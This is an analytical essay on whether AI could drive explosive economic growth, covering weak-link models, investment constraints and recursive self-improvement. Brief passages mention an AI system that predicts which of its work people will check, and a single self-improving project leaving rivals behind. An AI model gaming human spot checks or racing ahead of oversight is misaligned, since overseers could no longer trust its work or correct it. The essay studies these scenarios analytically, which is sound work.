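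Curves of this kind have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used one to predict an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson's fit of such a curve reached infinity in 2004. World output has doubled about three times since 1965, which by Roodman's estimate should have roughly tripled its growth rate, but the rate fell from nearly 6% to about 3%. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, but reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could either accelerate greatly or collapse.

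Long-run data on economic growth are more useful as evidence for a mechanism than for extrapolation. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes a loop in which more ideas produced more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880 richer people began to have fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI systems that do research could restore the loop, because output can buy more of them. A contributor to the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* also values the historical data mainly as support for this mechanism, and adds that the data contain very little information about the time between transitions.

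### Where the investment comes from

A new mode of growth requires investment. In 1998, many technology enthusiasts expected a single invention to soon make the whole economy grow explosively. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, replied that growth depends on the supply of investment as well as on technology, and that this supply depends on human nature.

People who expect to be richer tomorrow want a higher return before they will save today. In Hanson's model they want their discount rate, about 3% a year, plus the growth rate of consumption per person. Let σ be the share of investors' returns that has to go back into new capital, allowing for benefits that leak to others, and n the growth rate of population. Hanson's equations then give

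growth per person = (σ × 3% − n) / (1 − σ)

With population growing at 1.4% a year, as it was when he wrote:

| σ | Growth per person | Return on the worst project that investors fund |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (1995) | 2% | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 8% |
| 90% | 13% | 16% |
| 95% | 29% | 32% |

Saving here includes education and every other way of building productive capacity, which is why the 1995 figure is so high. Growth becomes explosive only as the saving rate σ approaches 100%, and people will save that much only if even the worst project they fund pays extremely well. A few spectacular projects are not enough. Investors race to be first, so they start each promising project as soon as it offers an ordinary return and forgo the extra profit that waiting would have brought.

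A technology that starts a fast mode therefore has to improve almost every kind of investment at once. Hanson gives free electricity as an example of a technology that would not. Consumers pay mostly for delivery, so the economy would gain little at first. He estimated that σ rose from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and would approach 100% around 2150 if the trend continued.

A machine that can do most human jobs comes much closer to meeting the condition. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson points out that wages are about two thirds of income in rich countries, while manufacturing is less than a tenth of American output. He concludes that replacing human labour could start a new growth mode, but that even radical nanotechnology could not if it only made manufacturing capital cheap. This difference explains how Hanson could put explosive growth a century and a half away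 in one 1998 paper and derive an 18-month doubling time in another.

The argument better explains why a takeover might slow down than why it could not start. Suppose the 45% sector needs three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. When it is 1% of the economy, its growth requires investment of 1.4% of world output, which the other 99% can easily supply. When it reaches 20% of the economy, after about eight years, its growth requires 27% of world output, roughly the world's total investment today. From then on, the sector has to finance its own growth, or people have to consume much less.

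### Selection among owners

The same arithmetic applies to populations, firms and investors, so those that reinvest more should end up holding most of the wealth. Suppose two families both earn 5% a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, and the other spends two percentage points of it. If the thrifty family starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it needs 230 years to reach half. Eight or nine generations would have to stay thrifty, without losing the fortune to taxes or to a spouse who spends it. Reinvestment also has to keep earning a good return. A firm that puts all its profits into a market with no room left to grow will fall behind a rival that pays its profits out to shareholders, who can invest them elsewhere.

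Over many rounds, selection favours the highest average logarithm of growth, not the highest average return. Suppose an investment gains 60% or loses 50% each year with equal probability. Its average return is 5%, but one good year and one bad year together turn 100 dollars into 80. Someone who keeps everything in it will almost certainly be ruined in the long run, and an investor earning a safe 2% will overtake them. Hanson, citing Lawrence Blume and David Easley among others, uses this result to argue that evolution should have given people roughly the attitude to risk that he assumes in his model. He derives their impatience similarly. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so selection should make parents value resources for a child one generation from now at half the value of resources today, which is a discount rate of about 3% a year.

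In Hanson's model, selection among savers does not speed up when the economy does. On the fast path, capital earns about 47% a year. An investor with a discount rate of 2% spends 2% of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows at about 45%. For an investor with a discount rate of 3%, it grows at about 44%. This one-point gap is the same as in a slow economy, and the more patient investor still needs 460 years to go from 1% of their combined wealth to half. Which assets people own matters far more than how thrifty they are. If someone spends the same 2% but keeps their savings in a bond that pays 5%, their share of the world's wealth halves every 20 months.

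The growth rate of machines doesn't determine who ends up rich. If people own the machines, the machines can do nearly all the work while people hold nearly all the wealth. If the machines own themselves, earn the same returns as people and reinvest everything, their wealth grows only about two percentage points a year faster than human investors' wealth. At that pace, their share of wealth would take 230 years to rise from 1% to half. The economy would double about 150 times in that period, which is far more growth than physical limits would allow.

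## Can slow tasks hold back an economy with very fast AI?

Computing power has grown enormously without taking a large share of the economy's income. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti show that information technology's share of American business income rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share stayed small because computing got cheaper faster than people found new uses for it.

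Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet did not speed up American growth. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's account of Jones's article. In his lecture slides, Jones offers a pessimistic reading in which those inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI would do the same. He also mentions radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are more of them today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

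Economists who doubt that AI will change growth suddenly often rely on some version of the weak-links argument, which holds that slow tasks can hold back an economy even when AI is very fast. The argument is precise enough to quantify.

### What infinite speed is worth

Take 100 people who all earn the same wage. Ninety do tasks that machines can take over, and ten do tasks that no machine can do. Now suppose that machines become infinitely fast at the work of the ninety, while the ten carry on as before. Jones and Tonetti's formula for the effect is

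output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − c))^(s / (1 − s))

where c is the share of costs that went to the automated tasks, here 0.9, and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set s at 0.3. At that value, infinite speed at 90% of the work multiplies output by only 2.7.

| Elasticity between tasks | Infinite speed at 90% of the work | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
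| 0.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Very little of this gain requires extreme speed. At an elasticity of 0.3, machines ten times as fast as people multiply output by 2.6, and making them infinitely fast adds only another 2%. So a forecast that AI will think billions of times faster than people is of almost no use for predicting output in such an economy. The share of the work that AI can do matters far more.

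The formula assumes that the ninety displaced people do nothing. If they could all learn the remaining work, ten times as many people would be doing it, and output would rise 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Jones and Tonetti's own examples rest on the same assumption. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less at 0.3. They put cognitive labour at a third of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18%. But if the displaced office workers became equally good electricians and nurses, and capital adjusted too, the gain would be closer to 80%. Retraining on that scale could take a generation, so 18% is probably the better estimate for the first few years but a poor one for the long run.

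In the full model people do move to the tasks that machines cannot yet do, and much of the growth comes from this. If capital keeps a steady share of income, then apart from some small terms

growth of output per person = x / (1 − s)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In American business x has averaged about 1.7% since 1950, which gives growth of 2.4%. Explosive growth of 30% would need an x of about 21%, meaning that machines take over half of whatever human work is left every three years or so. With an elasticity of 0.5 the required pace is 15% a year, and with 0.2 it is 24%.

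The elasticity therefore matters a great deal when the set of automated tasks is fixed, and much less when automation keeps spreading to new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's data, even the computer industry automated only about 4% of its remaining tasks a year. Explosive growth would need about five times that pace across the whole economy, and machines would have to multiply or improve fast enough to keep up.

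If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually stops accelerating. Suppose those tasks are 5% of the work, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and again nobody changes jobs. Making the other 95% infinitely fast then multiplies output by 3.6. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at their own tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

### Seventy years of automation

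Jones and Tonetti's model uses the same border rule as Hanson's. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Research also consists of tasks that machines can take over, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

To quantify this, Jones and Tonetti use official statistics for American private business and agriculture since 1950, and for four industries since 1987: computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. The statistics cover output, wages and capital income, but not how many tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines were doing them in each decade. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Their share of costs was much smaller than their share of tasks, with capital receiving only 42% of income in 2023.

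They infer from these figures that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They also estimate that if no more tasks had switched to machines after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then (growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) would not have happened. This is because improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little further growth.

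Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT count "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti named this measurement as the weak point in their results.

The elasticity of 0.3 has firmer but indirect support. Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labour overall, which should be higher than the elasticity between tasks because it includes the switching of tasks from people to machines. One review of many studies argues for an average of 0.3, and recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. The falling income share of computers is also consistent with a low elasticity, since an input that becomes abundant loses income share only when the elasticity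 is below 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their scenario model, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that some other estimates are above 1, and slow tasks are weak links only if the elasticity is below 1.

All these estimates come from economies in which machines did narrow jobs and relative quantities changed moderately. An elasticity measured when firms have twice as many machines per worker could be higher or lower when they have a million times as many.

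### What the model forecasts

Coey and others quote a forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without any acceleration. That figure comes from the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which used an elasticity of 0.5 and put the gain by 2060 at 19%. The March version lowers the elasticity to 0.3, and the gains fall to about 3% by 2040 and 13% by 2060. Both forecasts assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation.

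The other popular summary, that an explosion might become detectable only after 2100, is Coey's paraphrase. Jones and Tonetti themselves show a set of possible futures in which machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3%, or approach full automation without reaching it. Income explodes under full automation, and growth fades if the last 3% is never automated. But for 75 years, an economist living in one of these economies could not tell which it was from growth figures alone. For the same reason, historical data cannot settle whether the last weak links are permanent.

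If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose output is 1% higher. More research follows, then more ideas, better machines and more output. If this loop adds more than another 1%, growth explodes. The March version puts the strength at 0.95, just below the threshold. Long-run growth is then 19% a year, though the economy takes far more than a century to get there. In Jones and Tonetti's January version the strength was 1.40, which does mean an explosion, and they give a rule of thumb for its date:

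years until infinite output = 1 / ((strength − 1) × initial growth rate)

With initial growth of 1.4% a year, this puts infinite output 178 years away. So two months of revisions reversed the answer to whether growth explodes, but moved the forecast for 2060 by only six percentage points. Crossing the threshold alone makes little difference this century, because a strength of 1.05 would put infinite output about 1,400 years away.

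The forecast for 2040 is much more sensitive to research productivity. When Jones and Tonetti gave research productivity a one-time increase of 25% in the January version, the gain by 2040 rose from 4% to 22%. In *AI links, 8/21/2026*, Kling (2026) considers Jones's position fairly standard for an economist and quotes Jones's warning that it is "inherently speculative" and will probably be wrong in many ways.

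### Wrong numbers or wrong equations?

Coey published his critique on 11 March 2026, when only the historical run was available. His complaint that the data predate modern AI concerns the model's numbers, and Jones and Tonetti partly addressed it in their 29 March version. They added a run in which machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, when income per person is 2.4 times its old trend. Growth becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. These dates are already unreliable, because the run starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend. The run is more useful for showing how much the rate of machine improvement matters than for predicting when growth will accelerate.

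Bayesian Investor also objects to the numbers. He notes that the data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect recent AI. He expects robots that do general work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, whereas the slow run implies the 2040s or later. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce roughly his own growth forecast if it used his dates. If he is right about robots, their forecast is wrong, but their equations hold up fairly well.

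Coey's other objections are more fundamental. In the model, every new idea raises the productivity of machines by the same percentage at every task. Real inventors favor the tasks where success pays most, which are the weak links. In the example with infinitely fast machines, the remaining tenth of the work earns all the income, so anyone who could automate part of it would become very rich. Changing the model's numbers cannot capture this, because its equations don't include research aimed at particular tasks. But inventors have always worked on bottlenecks, and the measured automation rate already reflects their success. The omission therefore matters only if AI makes it easier to direct research at particular tasks, or if the rewards become much larger than before. Both seem likely in an economy where nearly everything else has become cheap.

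Jones and Tonetti's model represents digital workers only in part. Machines in the model can already replace people perfectly within any one task, so its equations can represent an AI that does a person's job. They can also represent an AI that starts replacing people in hundreds of tasks at once, as a jump in the model's values. But Coey wants a separate stock of digital workers that grows with its own investment. Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of output and spread it over capital in general, so investors in the model cannot direct more money to AI workers, however profitable these become. This fault in the equations biases the forecast downwards.

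The single stock of ideas is another such fault, and the most consequential one if AI research can speed up further AI research. Coey also doubts that each task is done entirely by a machine or entirely by a person. Many people now work with AI on the same task, and if better AI makes them faster at the tasks that limit output, growth could be higher than the model allows. Joint work also has a drawback, since it leaves a person in every task.

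Jones also warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can disable the chain. In his formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, an unlimited supply of something that accounts for 2% of costs raises output by 0.9%. Losing nine tenths of the same thing, with no time to find a replacement, cuts output by half. An AI system that is superhuman only at hacking could therefore do little for growth and still wreck the conditions under which people trade and own things, in which case weak links would not keep a gradual model valid.

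### Models in which growth explodes

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives the fullest statement of the opposing case. It identifies three drivers of explosive growth. The first is increasing returns. Twice as many workers and machines can make twice as much with existing ideas, and they also find new ideas, so output more than doubles. AI workers would strengthen this effect, because an economy can use its output to build more of them. The second driver is how quickly the AI workforce could grow. If it doubled every year, a workforce equal to a million people would equal about a billion after ten years. The third is a one-off gain from automation that arrives in a short time. A tenfold rise in output is growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, and under 5% a year if it takes fifty.

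Weak links most directly affect that one-off gain. Suppose machines reach infinite speed at 90% of the work over ten years, with an elasticity of 0.3. If displaced workers stay idle, growth averages about 10% a year over the decade. If they all move to the remaining work, it averages 39%. So an economy with a low elasticity can still pass the threshold for explosive growth, at least for a while, if automation is fast and people can change jobs quickly, though the second condition gets far less attention.

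Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, and slow automation. They find most of these unlikely to be decisive, but conclude that explosive growth is plausible and that high confidence in it is unwarranted. This is partly because economists have tested growth models on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows how well the models work at ten times that rate. An elasticity measured in the twentieth century may not hold at that rate either.

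*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, links computing power, algorithms and automation to the wider economy in an interactive simulator. Its investors decide how much to spend on AI, and pay extra if they expand investment too quickly. Such frictions slow growth but put no ceiling on output, whereas a permanent weak link does. For example, suppose a machine earns its own price every year, and all the earnings go into more machines. If new machines arrive at once, their number doubles every eight months. If each takes a year to arrive, the number doubles every 15 months, so the delay nearly halves the growth rate.

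Korinek and colleagues combine weak links with frictions. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Cognitive wages end up 11.5% below their path without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34% above theirs, which shows that the bottleneck is in those other occupations.

Far less automation is enough in a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Korinek is one of them, so the same economist has helped to build both a model that can explode and one that cannot. A simplified version with a single sector shows how partial automation can be enough. Suppose people earn two thirds of income, and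 AI takes over a fraction a of their tasks in both production and research. Let r be the returns to research effort, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. An economy with 1% more output can buy 1% more AI workers but no more people, so research input rises by a per cent and technology by r × a per cent. Growth explodes when

r × a > (2/3) × (1 − a)

where the right-hand side is the share of production that still depends on people. If r is one third, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for ideas in general, AI has to take over 67% of human tasks. If r is 1, it has to take over 40%. Their computer run implies about 3.3 for the productivity of machines, and with that value 17% is enough. Where technology improves that readily, growth can explode while people still do most of their present work.

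But the calculation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, and so do Davidson and colleagues. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states this assumption plainly: tasks that only people can do cannot hold back output. Suppose AI workers do 10% of the work, earn 10% of income, and become ten times as numerous. At an elasticity of 1, they still earn 10%, and another 1% of them still adds 0.1% to output. At 0.5, their share of income falls to 1.1%, and at 0.3 to less than 0.1%. The feedback that pushed the economy over the threshold then almost disappears, and growth gradually slows unless AI keeps taking over new tasks.

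Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. They are correct, and the 21% a year calculated above reflects that condition. So an economy with weak links has no tipping point at any fixed share of automated tasks short of 100%, and automation has to continue. Crossing the threshold also does not determine the timing. World Commerce Review explains that an economy only slightly above it may take many decades to show any difference. The six years in the simulation depend heavily on how far software research can accelerate itself.

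### Which slow tasks would be the last?

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, but Restrepo (2025) does not. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if the economy can. Producing energy is plausibly a bottleneck, and live theatre is plausibly supplementary. In his model, computing power can do any job, given enough of it, and as it grows it takes over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work forever, but this does not slow growth, because the economy can grow without more of that work.

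Under Restrepo's definition, a list of jobs that people will always do is not enough to argue that growth will be slow. Jones and Tonetti mention caring for a dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. An economy could multiply its output of steel, medicine and computers while people went on playing football, but not if nobody rewired buildings. Anyone who argues that weak links will slow growth therefore has to show, for each task, that machines will not do it and that growth needs it. The dispute is about equations, because a model in which every task is essential cannot include supplementary work, which growth does not need.

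Physical work is the obvious candidate for the last bottleneck. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's contribution to new ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research needs laboratories, equipment and people to run them. They regard this as a lower bound. But their model keeps physical tasks slow by assuming no rapid progress in robotics. The 34% rise in wages outside cognitive work would give firms a strong reason to build robots.

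Bayesian Investor argues that software is no longer the main obstacle to such robots. He thinks training one for a new task may be expensive but takes mostly computing power and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. If so, physical work would be a weak link for years rather than decades. Jones's slides give a slower example, self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Both may be right, because one system that learns many tasks would not need 20 years for each.

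Checking AI's work could remain a bottleneck for longer. In Esposito and Zhang's example, a person needs a fifth of the old working time to check what the machine did. If that were true of all work, output per person could rise at most fivefold, however fast the machines. If people checked only one piece of work in a hundred, the limit would be 500-fold. Spot checks are good enough for support requests, where mistakes do little harm. They work much less well for bridges or new drugs, or for an AI system that can predict which of its work a person will check. A very capable system that people cannot trust may therefore add less to output than a weaker one that they can.

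The last bottleneck could be something other than human labour. Bayesian Investor expects limits on energy to matter more than labour after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources, and the time that organisations and politics take to change. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, but if their supply stayed fixed while everything else became unlimited, output would rise only 3.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, or 20-fold at 0.5. Full automation of human work would then run into another bottleneck, unless machines could also find more energy and materials or use less of them.

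## Can AI research speed up faster than any economic model allows?

In most of the models so far, research is one activity among many, and it affects growth through the productivity of workers and machines. Yudkowsky thinks these models miss the most important case, an AI that does AI research. Such an AI can improve the system doing the research, and it can do so inside one laboratory without waiting for the rest of the economy to grow. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Most of the later dispute is about whether that certainty was justified.

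### A researcher that improves itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky starts with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction grows when k is above 1 and dies out when k is below 1. The Chicago reactor ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. If all of them had come out at once, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

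For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement leads to, and the delay is the time each round takes. New software can run the same day, whereas a better chip may need a new factory. Yudkowsky uses k to separate three views, without claiming that AI resembles uranium. If k is well below 1, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, the world economy speeds up gradually and people have time to react, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If it is far above 1 and the delays are short, one AI system could improve enormously before anyone else caught up.

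He expects the last of these mainly because all recorded growth was produced by people with much the same brains. Farming, science and computers all brought gains, but nobody could use those gains to build a bigger or faster brain. Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique, meaning that a pattern observed under one set of conditions may fail when the conditions change. Hanson's extrapolation from growth modes relies on the opposite principle, called the outside view, that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more accurate than forecasts based on a detailed story about the present one.

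Yudkowsky imagines engineers who double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those chips, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He thinks faster engineers would improve chips more quickly than the old trend, though he doesn't believe the 36-month figure.

The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but if each took 15% more than the one before, speed would still become infinite after 42 months. The assumption that engineers never have to wait matters much more. Suppose 6 of the 18 months go to building and testing, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and never less than six. Progress approaches a steady rate of one doubling every six months, and Hanson's growth formula works again with that rate.

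### Returns above and below 1

Economists have had an equation for this kind of feedback since 1995, when Charles Jones proposed it for technology in general:

yearly progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ / β. If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far makes the technology four times as good.

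Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much research. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI gets through it twice as fast. If nobody duplicates work and the first doubling takes a year:

| Returns to research effort | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | What happens later |
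|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | progress stays steady |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | infinite after 41 months |

So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Even if AI does all of its own research, its progress still slows down if the returns are below 1. Duplicated work doesn't change that threshold, but it makes both the acceleration and the slowdown milder.

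In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. They treat an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, as a stronger claim. An acceleration can stop, because returns may fall. For example, if r in the table's last row fell below 1 after four doublings, the software would be 16 times as good after 31 months but would improve more and more slowly from there.

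Economic models can therefore represent recursive self-improvement, and several now do. If r is above 1, a model without this feedback has the wrong equations, but the equation it needs comes from growth theory.

### Would one project leave the rest behind?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Both thought machine intelligence could bring very fast growth, but they disagreed about whether a single project could achieve it more or less alone.

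Yudkowsky argued that earlier tools had fed back only weakly on the people who made them. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built tools to help it build better tools. The tools sped up part of the team's work and left the team's brains as they were, so nothing ran away. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would have no such fixed part. Nor did he expect its discoveries to spread through trade as ordinary inventions do. A discovery about how one AI thinks might be useless in a rival built on different principles, and the owner would have little reason to sell it. (He also expected such an AI to invent nanotechnology, and so to stop needing suppliers.)

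Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small advances by many people, and that grand insights play only a minor part. He thought a capable AI would depend mostly on a huge stock of specific knowledge that no single project could assemble, so projects that bought or shared parts would advance faster than one that made everything itself. He also pointed out that firms and countries have always used their own products to improve themselves, and none has gone from a tiny share of the world economy to most of it in a few weeks.

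Whether a small lead grows or shrinks depends on r, the returns to research effort. Suppose two projects are identical except that one is three months ahead. If r is 1, the leader's software stays 19% better. If r is 0.5, its advantage shrinks. If r is 2, its software starts 15% better, is four times as good three months before the equation reaches infinity for the leader, and is 16 times as good with one month left. So Yudkowsky is right that strong feedback can turn a slight lead into an overwhelming one. But if the follower can copy everything after one month, the leader's software is only 1.8 times as good with three months left, instead of four. Hanson's case therefore depends on how fast ideas leak, and on whether they keep leaking when the leader has most to gain from secrecy.

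### What the estimates say

The standard equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks.

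In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, because the slower of the two limits the pace of research. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow progress, as weak links do in the wider economy. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no additional workers.

To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. After he removes the part of the trend that came from additional computing, the returns are 3.45. The calculation assumes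 that 96 test tasks, mostly in software, have the same spread of lengths as real AI research, which surely contains more long and vague work. With his lowest value for that spread and the other inputs unchanged, the returns are still about 1.4.

Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that it has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, while research labour has grown at 0.86, so the returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten. Using the falling price of running AI models would give returns of 1.36, while counting only the improvements that work at any scale would give 0.1. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and too old.

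He also collects earlier estimates of the returns to software research from other fields. Putting them into the simple calculation above, with a first doubling of one year, gives very different dates:

| Basis of the estimate | Returns | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 15% longer | never |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 4% shorter | 23 years |
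| Computer vision | 1.26 | 13% shorter | 7.5 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 28% shorter | 3.6 years |

An explosion that takes 23 years would leave plenty of time for chips, factories and laws to change, so it would make little sense to assume they stay fixed. AI research would outpace the economy only if returns were well above 1, and the range for language models alone is 1.07 to 3.21.

The explosion that Davidson and colleagues simulate is partly economic, because higher output also pays for more research. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that self-improving machines would speed up the economy's transformation, but might not be enough to cause it unless machines can also do the rest of production.

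### How much AI speeds up research now

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. OpenAI believes it now has an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

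Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Writing more code doesn't speed up AI research by the same proportion. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the field back. If writing code is a third of AI research and becomes eight times as fast, research speeds up by 55%, assuming Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks and that nobody changes jobs. Under the same assumptions, infinitely fast coding would speed it up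 by 89%. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its figures. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, and researchers hand over very little high-level planning.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback has passed the threshold. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI software adds about 0.065 points to the index, and that the returns to research effort are about 1. If these estimates are right, the loop sustains itself when each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

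Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company released in February 2025, when AI coding help had no clear effect on engineers' output. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point.

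However, these are averages, and the benefit per point seems to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, already above the threshold. The calculation therefore suggests that the acceleration was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but it is much weaker evidence about the present.

Feedback below the runaway threshold still speeds up software progress. At 9% per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. As long as laboratories keep adding people and chips, this eventually makes software progress about 2.3 times as fast as those additions alone would. Reinvestment has the same effect through the denominator of Hanson's growth formula.

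Better AI also brings in money for more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the two loops together would exceed 1 if each point on the index also raised a company's spending on training computers by 7%. They leave the second loop out of their estimate, partly because it would be slower. This loop also supports part of Hanson's case, since a laboratory that accelerates this way depends on customers, investors and chipmakers throughout.

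### Computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, a million additional AI researchers will mostly wait for chips to become available. Economists have tried to measure how far better thinking can replace experiments, but the results are inconclusive. Tadepalli's model includes neither experiments nor training, so its 49% does not account for this bottleneck.

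Some improvements also work only at large scale. Tadepalli cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in AI efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on the amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once their level exceeds the amount of computing available for training. A laboratory with 100 units of computing would double its AI's capability by improving its algorithms from 50 to 100, but would gain nothing by improving them from 100 to a million. However, researchers may have found improvements that depend on scale because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for other kinds.

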